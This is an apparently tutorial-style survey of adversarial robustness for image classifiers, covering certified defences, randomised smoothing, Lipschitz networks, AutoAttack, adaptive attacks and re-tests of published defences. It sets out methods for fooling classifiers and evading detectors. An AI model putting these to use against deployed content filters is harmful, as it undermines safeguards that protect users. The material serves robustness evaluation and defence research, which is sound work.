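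In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a perceptual distance for adversarial training. It measures how differently a neural network responds internally to two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The defender trains on any change that stays within a set limit on this distance. In principle, one limit can cover colour shifts, warping and small pixel changes, as well as kinds of change that the defender never listed.

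A neural network computes the perceptual distance, so an attacker may be able to find changes that people notice but the network rates as small. Training also takes more computation, because each attack step must calculate the distance. A plainly visible patch falls outside a small perceptual budget, just as it falls outside a small pixel budget.

### Changes that should alter the label

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer when the right answer has changed. With binarisation, for example, someone can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below the 0.5 threshold, which a person sees easily against a black background. Binarisation turns those strokes back to black, so the classifier receives the original 1 and labels the image a 1.

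*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* tested how often this can happen within ordinary budgets, using an attack that ignores the classifier. For $L_0$, the attack works as follows.

1. Take a test digit and search the training images with other labels for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size.
2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into regions.
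3. Copy different combinations of regions onto the test digit.
4. Use an image generator to judge which result looks most like a digit of the new class.

The $L_0$ attack changed 25.9 pixels on average. The $L_\infty$ attack was simpler and blended the digit towards a suitable image from another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3.

The researchers applied both attacks to 100 test digits and showed the results to 40 people, mixed with unaltered digits. The most common answer differed from the original label for 55% of the $L_0$ images and 21% of the $L_\infty$ images. When 70% of viewers had to agree on the new label, these figures fell to 48% and 14%. All the viewers labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly.

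On the 21 successful $L_\infty$ images, every network tested kept the original label, except for one network that got a single image right. The ordinary network failed on all 21, so these images don't show that adversarial training made the problem worse. The evidence for that comes from the $L_0$ images, where the ordinary network matched people's labels 54% of the time and one built to resist $L_0$ changes matched them 38% of the time. This is a difference of about nine images out of 55, and some other robust classifiers did as well as the ordinary one.

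The standard test at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ requires a classifier to keep the original label for every change within the budget. If, as the human study suggests, people would relabel 21% of digits after some allowed change, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most 79%, or 86% under the stricter rule. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 88% to 89%, so some of its measured robustness must then come from keeping labels that people would change. However, the study's sample of 100 digits leaves a margin of error of several points.

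The same caution applies to $L_0$. It took a median of 36 changed pixels to make Schott and colleagues' binarised design give a wrong answer. That is more than the average of 25.9 that was enough to change the label for people in about half of the cases. On those label-changing images, the design agreed with people only 47% of the time.

A larger budget is therefore not always a stricter test of a classifier. Before choosing a larger budget, a defender should show people images altered by that amount, including images blended towards other classes, and reduce the budget if people often label them differently from the originals. Random noise of the same size would be a poor check, because it rarely makes one digit look like another. A single budget may also not suit every class, since some pairs of digits need much smaller changes than others to turn one into the other.

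## Defences that come with a proof

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the classifier's label for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are labelled correctly and have such a proof, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For thresholded digits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Chen and colleagues' exhaustive check brought the two bounds within 1.3 points of each other. On photographs the bounds are much further apart, and proofs cover only small budgets.

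A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image will stay wrong throughout the certified region. The guarantee is still useful when an attacker may already have altered the image. If the certificate covers a radius of 0.3 around the received image and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original lies inside the region and would have had the same label.

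### Carrying ranges through the layers

Checking every possible change exactly is rarely practical. For ordinary networks the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Conservative methods are faster, but they sometimes fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

Interval bounds are the simplest conservative method. The defender replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker can give it, computes the range of every intermediate value layer by layer, and checks that the correct class still wins in the worst case. For example, suppose a toy network has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and two intermediate values, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. The correct class wins by a margin of $h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$, which is 0.5 for this image.

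1. With a budget of 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Then $h_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and $h_2$ between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. The margin is at least 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1. It is positive, so the image is certified.

With a budget of 0.15, the same calculation gives a lowest margin of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the proof fails. The network is still robust, because its margin simplifies to $2x_2 - 0.3$ and never falls below 0.2. The interval calculation gives a negative margin because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires a dark $x_1$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires a bright $x_1$.

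This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the bounds are of little use unless the network is trained to keep them tight, which restricts what it can learn. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that nobody had made methods of this kind work on networks large enough for ImageNet. The guarantees also depend on the data. With a related method, Ding and colleagues could guarantee correct labels for far more binarised MNIST digits than ordinary ones.

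### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The proof applies to the vote, so it does not require analysing the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues did not invent the method, but they proved the largest radius around an image within which the vote alone can guarantee the same result.

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classify 100 such copies and note the most common label.
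2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label. Fresh copies are needed because the label that happened to win the first vote may owe its lead to luck.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the label's true probability. The bound is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the label and the certified $L_2$ radius. Otherwise abstain.

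The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability $p$. Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies agree, which gives $p = 0.9$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof works because changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The two clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. In the worst case, every wrong answer lies on the side towards which the cloud moves, and the winning label's probability falls to

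$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.16 leaves the label with at least 74% of the votes, and a change of 0.32 could reduce its share to 50%. The proof does not depend on the network's design or size, which is why smoothing worked on ImageNet when other provable defences did not.

An $L_2$ radius of 0.32 is small by the usual standard for photographs. An $L_\infty$ attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount makes a total change $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4$ times as long as the change to each value. The certificate therefore covers only 0.32/55.4 = 0.0058 per value, or about 1.5/255. Covering 8/255 would take an $L_2$ radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof could certify a larger radius from the same vote alone, because for any longer change, some classifier with that vote would give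 a different answer.

More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. Using more noisy copies increases the radius slowly. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, which is 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

An ordinary classifier does badly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The alternative is to remove the noise first. A denoiser and a classifier together are just another classifier, so the proof still applies as long as the vote runs over noisy copies. (Without the noise and the vote, a denoiser is only an unproved way of cleaning the input.)

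In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They matched the noise level to a step of the diffusion process, had the model estimate the noise and subtracted the estimate in one go. Running the full chain of steps would be slower and let errors accumulate.

The estimate is imperfect, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that denoised CIFAR-10 images lay further from the originals as the noise increased. They applied the idea of adversarial training to the noise, adjusting random noise in the direction that raised the classifier's loss after denoising, then training the classifier on the result.

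On ImageNet at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, they certified 62% of images with an unmodified classifier, 68% after training on ordinary denoised images and 74% with their own method. They tested only 100 images, so the gain from 68% to 74% is six images. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8%, on 500 images.

### Networks with a limited slope

Another family of defences gives a certificate from a single pass through the network, with no sampling. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the list of scores can change, in $L_2$ length, per unit of change in the image. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, the label can't change within

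$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for an attacker who lowers one score while raising the other. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.6, the radius is 0.42.

A large margin is evidence of robustness only if $L$ is known and small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but an $L_2$ change of about 0.07 was enough to remove that margin. A network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on $L$, but in ordinary networks this bound is usually far too large to be useful.

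*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the product at 1 by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and scales this design to two billion weights. As in adversarial training, generated images helped, raising one network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.28 from 58.8% to 68.0%. Standard transformers don't fit this approach because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

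### Certified scores beside scores under attack

An $L_2$ change of length 1.0 can move one pixel value across its whole range, 100 values by 25/255 each, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. SmoothAdv, in the table, is a 2019 version of smoothing that trains the classifier on adversarial examples made to change the result of the vote.

| Dataset | $L_2$ radius | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
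| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 84.3% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | Smoothing with diffusion | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | Smoothing with diffusion | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
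| ImageNet | 0.50 | Smoothing, 2019 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | Smoothing with diffusion | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | Smoothing with diffusion | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3.00 | Smoothing with diffusion | 68% | 29% |

Hu and colleagues claim the best results among Lipschitz methods, but smoothing certifies more at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv reaches 63.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.50, compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. The gap is very large on ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a small, older classifier on CIFAR-10 to allow a fair comparison, so smoothing could probably do better on that dataset too with a larger, newer one.

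Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than CIFAR-10 images at the same radius, although ImageNet is the harder task. Resolution probably explains much of this. A larger image stays recognisable under more noise because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing, so their noise partly cancels when averaged.

Scionis and colleagues measured 77.1% accuracy under attack for an $L_2$-trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.5, nearly 14 points above the best certified figure in the table, 63.4%. These are different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how loose the proofs are. The attacked network's true robust accuracy may be lower than 77.1%, and the certified network's is probably higher than 63.4%.

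At the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the gap is much wider. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack. Smoothing would need an $L_2$ radius of 1.74 to cover that budget, and its certified accuracy is only 46.6% at a radius of 1.0. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 23% at 1.74.

Certified accuracy is sometimes higher than accuracy under attack. At an $L_2$ budget of 3.0 on ImageNet, one of the strongest networks that Scionis and colleagues attacked kept 27.4% accuracy, slightly less than the 29% that smoothing certifies. That network was trained only against $L_\infty$ changes, and the 29% is a rough estimate from 100 photographs. Still, a defender who mainly expects $L_2$ changes to large photographs may lose little accuracy under attack by choosing a defence with a proof.

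### Time, abstentions and clean accuracy

Certifying an image with smoothing is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time, but it abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

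An attacker can also cause abstentions by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied. This works even within the certified radius, because the proof guarantees that the correct label stays ahead but not by how much. A filter for banned images should therefore send undecided cases to a person instead of letting them through.

Noise also lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers scored 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. Diffusion denoisers have recovered much of this loss, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying robustness only against small attacks and reducing accuracy on clean images.

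Hu and colleagues also object that a method which may wrongly certify one image in a thousand is unfit for security-critical use, and that reducing this risk takes many more noisy copies. In the worked example, however, cutting the permitted error rate to one in a million shrinks the radius by less than 1% with the same 100,000 copies. The time each certificate takes is the more serious obstacle.

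No certificate in the table covers changes beyond its $L_2$ radius. The patch described in the previous section has an $L_2$ length of about 43, and the largest radius in the table is 3.0. Rotations and one-pixel shifts will usually exceed these radii too.

### Whether a later attack can overturn a certificate

Supporters of certified defences accept lower scores because no new attack within the same budget can reduce them, even if the attacker knows every weight. Cohen and colleagues describe the history of other defences as a cat-and-mouse game, in which stronger attacks broke many that had seemed robust. Maini and colleagues' network, for example, scored much lower when others retested it. Cohen and colleagues' certified score of 49% on ImageNet is still a valid lower bound for their 2019 classifier, apart from the small error rate that sampling allows.

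This argument is sound as long as the program computes what the theorem requires. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found serious flaws in the published code for one Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an $L_2$ radius of 1.58, yet adversarial examples existed within that radius. Talluri reports that another project found bugs in three established verification programs.

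Rounding and approximation can cause such errors without any obvious mistake in the code. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic to save time, which makes its constant depend on rounding throughout the system. A defender should therefore also attack a certified classifier inside its certified radius. For a method that involves no sampling, a single successful attack there means the proof or the program is wrong.

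## How to test a claimed defence

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so the only evidence for them is that attacks have failed. The six steps below help a tester judge whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack was weak. They can expose a weak defence, but they can't prove that a defence will withstand every future attack.

### 1. Fix the threat model and check clean accuracy

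Before attacking, the tester should write down exactly what the defence claims, because a claim as vague as "improves robustness" can't be refuted. Athalye and colleagues give a complete example: 90% accuracy against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. A single experiment can refute a claim this exact.

The threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time. A defence is not more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

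The tester also has to keep changes to the image within the claimed limit. If a defence is claimed to be robust to $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, fooling it with a larger change does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

The next thing to measure is the complete system's accuracy on clean images. Where attacks are rare and do little harm, even a small loss of clean accuracy may be worse than the attacks. Some defences are detectors, which refuse to label suspicious images. A detector that rejects every image lets no adversarial examples through, so its robust accuracy is meaningless without the share of clean images it rejects. Carlini and colleagues recommend a ROC curve, which plots the share of adversarial images caught against the share of clean images wrongly rejected as the detection threshold varies.

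### 2. Attack the whole pipeline

The attack has to cover every step from the uploaded file to the final label, including any resizing, rounding or denoising. A tester who attacks the network alone and then passes the altered images through the preprocessing has only carried out a transfer attack.

For a step with no useful gradient, the tester can use BPDA with a smooth substitute for that step. BPDA also helps with cleaning programs that run a network many times, because the gradient through the long computation can become extremely small or large. To check the substitute, the tester can put the step in front of an undefended network and attack the two together. If the step isn't supposed to provide robustness itself, accuracy should fall almost to zero. If accuracy stays well above zero in that case, the substitute is probably at fault.

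Randomness causes a different problem. When a defence randomly resizes each image or adds noise to it, the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over $n$ draws at every step:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_i(x), y)$$

Here $t_i$ is the preprocessing with its $i$-th set of random choices. Averaging over $n$ draws keeps the part of the gradient that all draws share and shrinks the random part by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, or about three for ten draws. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. For defences that clean images with a diffusion model, Talluri recommends at least 50 draws, because tests with too few had overstated these defences' robustness.

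If a defence makes random choices, the tester should fix them at one value and attack that version before averaging over many draws. If this attack fails, it probably contains a mistake. An image that fools the classifier on a moderate number of draws will often fool it on new ones too, so a huge number of possible random choices does not by itself protect the classifier.

The tester must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten, which favours the defence. An attacker who can upload the same image repeatedly needs only one error. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of draws, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten uploads succeeds.

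### 3. Look for gradient masking

Some attacks should never do worse than others, because they can do everything the others can and more. When the weaker attack wins, the stronger one is not working properly, and gradient masking is the usual reason. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck where the gradient no longer leads to a higher loss.
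- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack and has the gradient as well. If attacks that use the gradient do worse than attacks that ignore it, the gradient is misleading.
- **An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.** With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so a successful change certainly exists. Even at 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, which limits accuracy to 10% on ten equally common classes.
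- **Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Random changes do much less harm than coordinated ones, so if one of 100,000 fools the classifier, a working gradient attack should have succeeded too.
- **A larger budget does not help the attacker.** Every change allowed within the smaller budget is also allowed within the larger one.

One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack on CIFAR-10, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. The white-box attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

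For the random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand random changes each, starting with large changes and trying only smaller ones after each success. They also advise comparing attacks image by image. A gradient attack can have the higher success rate overall and still fail on images where a black-box attack succeeds, and those images are the best place to look for the fault.

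A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients. Randomised classifiers, for instance, defeat most black-box attacks, so comparing white-box and black-box attacks may not reveal the masking.

### 4. Run a standard suite

The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to run without any tuning. It combines four attacks:

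- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a different loss, called DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It is aimed at the same number of wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

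Ordinary PGD requires the tester to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs, using large steps to explore the budget and then smaller ones to refine the result. It starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

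The loss can also mislead. Suppose a network's three highest scores are 120 for the correct class, 0 and −40. The probability of a wrong label is about $10^{-52}$, which is smaller than any positive number that single-precision arithmetic can store. The computer rounds it to zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, and PGD can't move. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

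$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example the loss is −120/160 = −0.75, and it stays −0.75 if the network divides all its scores by ten. On one published CIFAR-10 network, APGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.16% with the DLR loss.

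None of the four attacks is reliable alone. Across 49 published networks, APGD with DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70, and APGD with cross-entropy up to 89.

The four separate scores also help reveal gradient masking. One network in the comparison was designed to scramble its gradients. The best gradient attack left it with 32.34% accuracy, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left it with 20.44%.

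However, a defence that shows a warning sign can still be useful. On MNIST, Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks on a network with proven robustness, cutting its accuracy to 93.97%, compared with 94.88% for the gradient attacks. The proof guarantees at least 93.32% accuracy under attack, so the gradient attacks missed only a few adversarial examples. The full AutoAttack score of 93.96% was within 0.7 points of the true robust accuracy.

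Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. It gave a lower score than the published figure for all but one of the 49 networks. A defence that fails it is certainly weaker than claimed, but passing is not enough, because the attacks are not tailored to the particular defence. AutoAttack does have a separate version for randomised defences, which averages 20 gradients per step. This version leaves out FAB because FAB's images lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a small random shift can stop them fooling the network.

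Stronger attacks also exist. Talluri reports that one later attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one budget. Scionis and colleagues built their 2026 suites from attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives the accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes found for five images have lengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3, accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. The researchers chose the mix of attacks on 17 networks and tested it on 13 others, using up to 12,000 passes through the network per image.

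| Measure | Networks where the new suite equalled or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $L_1$ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $L_\infty$ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

At these standard budgets, the new suite mainly finds $L_2$ changes that AutoAttack misses, mostly on large photographs. Accuracy under $L_2$ attack is on average 2.9 points lower with the new suite than with AutoAttack on the five ImageNet networks, but only 0.7 points lower on the eight CIFAR-10 networks. On one ImageNet network, accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. $L_2$ results on ImageNet that rely on AutoAttack alone may therefore be several points too high. The new method also covers $L_0$ changes, which AutoAttack does not test.

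The suites come in three sizes, which can save time when comparing defences. More computation can only lower the measured accuracy, so if a new defence is less accurate at every budget after 4,000 passes than the existing one is after 12,000, the tester can reject it without further testing. These suites rely on gradients, so the tester still needs a black-box attack such as Square Attack.

### 5. Design an attack for this defence

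To design an adaptive attack, testers first ask why standard attacks might fail on the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

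1. Read the paper and the code, and write down possible reasons why the original tests failed to find adversarial examples.
2. Identify the parts that the defence depends on. A complicated defence often fails once one or two of its components do.
3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
4. Maximise it with ordinary gradient steps. If the gradient is unhelpful, try a black-box method on the same loss.
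5. Study the images on which the attack failed, revise the loss and try again.

The attack's loss needs to be chosen carefully, because even cross-entropy can rank an image that the classifier gets right above one that fools it. Suppose the classifier gives one altered image a probability of 45% for the correct class and 27.5% for each of two wrong classes. It gives another image 48% for the correct class, 50% for one wrong class and 2% for the other. Cross-entropy is higher for the first image (0.80 against 0.73), but only the second fools the classifier. Subtracting the correct class's logit from the highest wrong logit gives −0.49 for the first image and 0.04 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

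An attack used to test a detector has to fool both the classifier and the detector at once. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten detection methods by choosing a suitable loss for each. A direct approach is to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's score below its alarm threshold, but these two goals can require conflicting changes to the image.

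Tramèr and colleagues often used a simpler goal. They took an ordinary image $x^*$ from another class and altered $x$ until an inner layer of the network, $h$, gave nearly the same output for both:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \|h(x+\delta) - h(x^*)\|$$

If the match is close, the classifier gives the altered image the label of $x^*$. A detector that relies on the same layer will also treat it much like $x^*$, an unaltered picture.

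A new attack needs testing too. Carlini and colleagues advise running it on a defence that others have already broken, or on a network built with a deliberate weakness. If the attack fails there, its failure against the new defence is not evidence that the defence is robust.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark that tested whether language models can automate them. The best AI agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code, and a stronger model reached 21% on the real code. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates probably understate what an agent can do now, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence works.

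### 6. Count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it

An attacker needs only one successful attack per image and can use a different attack on each. The invented example below has ten images, all classified correctly before the attacks. A tick means the image is still classified correctly after the attack.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
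| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| Attack C | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
| All three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |

A paper that reports each attack separately would show 70% three times, and a reader might take 70% as the robust accuracy. The correct figure is 40%. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the classifier is right on image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting

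$$\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \min_{a} f(a(x)) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \min_{a} \; \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}} \; f(a(x)).$$

The gap is usually much smaller in practice, because one strong attack finds most of what the others find. For one network that Croce and Hein tested, the four parts of AutoAttack separately left accuracy at 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and together they left it at 29.35%. The gap can be much larger when the attacker can choose between different kinds of change. Talluri measured a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when attacks used several measures.

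### Checklist for a results table

Carlini and colleagues based their 2019 checklist on flaws that had already spoiled published tests. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences fail some items. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that researchers have since added numerical indicators that can hint at a failed test. The following points draw on the 2019 list and the later work described above.

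- The paper states the measure, the budget and what the attacker knows.
- Clean accuracy appears beside robust accuracy for the same network. For a detector, the paper also gives the share of clean images it rejects.
- The same attack brings an undefended network close to 0%. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak to show anything about the defence.
- The attacks differ in kind. FGSM, PGD and the "basic iterative method" do not make a varied set, since the last is PGD without the random start. The table should include a black-box attack, a transfer attack and at least one attack that the designers did not use in training.
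- The adaptive attack gives the lowest accuracy. If a standard attack does better, the adaptive one is faulty.
- The paper gives the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts, and doubling the steps does not lower accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
- Accuracy falls as the budget grows and eventually reaches zero.
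- The table includes the worst case per image, as in the sixth step.
- Competing defences appear with the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for them, even if their designers claimed more.
- A defence combined with adversarial training beats adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations were less robust, because the designers had trained the network against an attack that their own defence weakened.
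- The test used enough images. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 images and 10 points with 100.
- The code and the trained network are public. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested a group of defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

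## What became of published defences

Most published defences turned out to be much weaker than their designers claimed. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 of them, and 30 did worse than in their original tests. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. Testing has improved since then, but in 2024 a defence that had done well against AutoAttack still failed within months.

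### The three large re-tests

| Study | How the researchers chose the defences | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detectors from the first seven papers to propose them | 10 | An attacker could evade all ten |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Papers at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 9 | Six failed completely, one failed partly, two held |
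| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Papers from three leading conferences, picked for variety | 13 | All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy |

The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues comes closest to a complete survey. It covered nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking that results directly from a defence's design.

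Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences by hand. Each had passed peer review and illustrated a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. All thirteen failed, and this was not because they left out defences that held up, since they made the selection before testing and reported every result. But because the sample was hand-picked, it can't show what share of all defences would fail.

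Almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their defences in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues showed, using existing techniques, that most of the thirteen defended networks were no more accurate under attack than an undefended one. They contacted the designers of every defence before publishing, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that nobody had yet tested the underlying ideas well enough to show that they help, not that the ideas are worthless.

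### Detectors

A detector only has to flag altered images, which sounds easier than labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but had no access to the trained detector.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Their designers had mostly tested them on weak attacks such as FGSM. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the changes that evaded the detectors were still too small to see.

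Two of the detectors each used a network trained to recognise adversarial examples. They caught nearly all the altered digits that standard attacks produced, but an attacker who knew about the detector succeeded every time. Against one of the two, the attacker's changes had to be only about 10% larger than without the detector.

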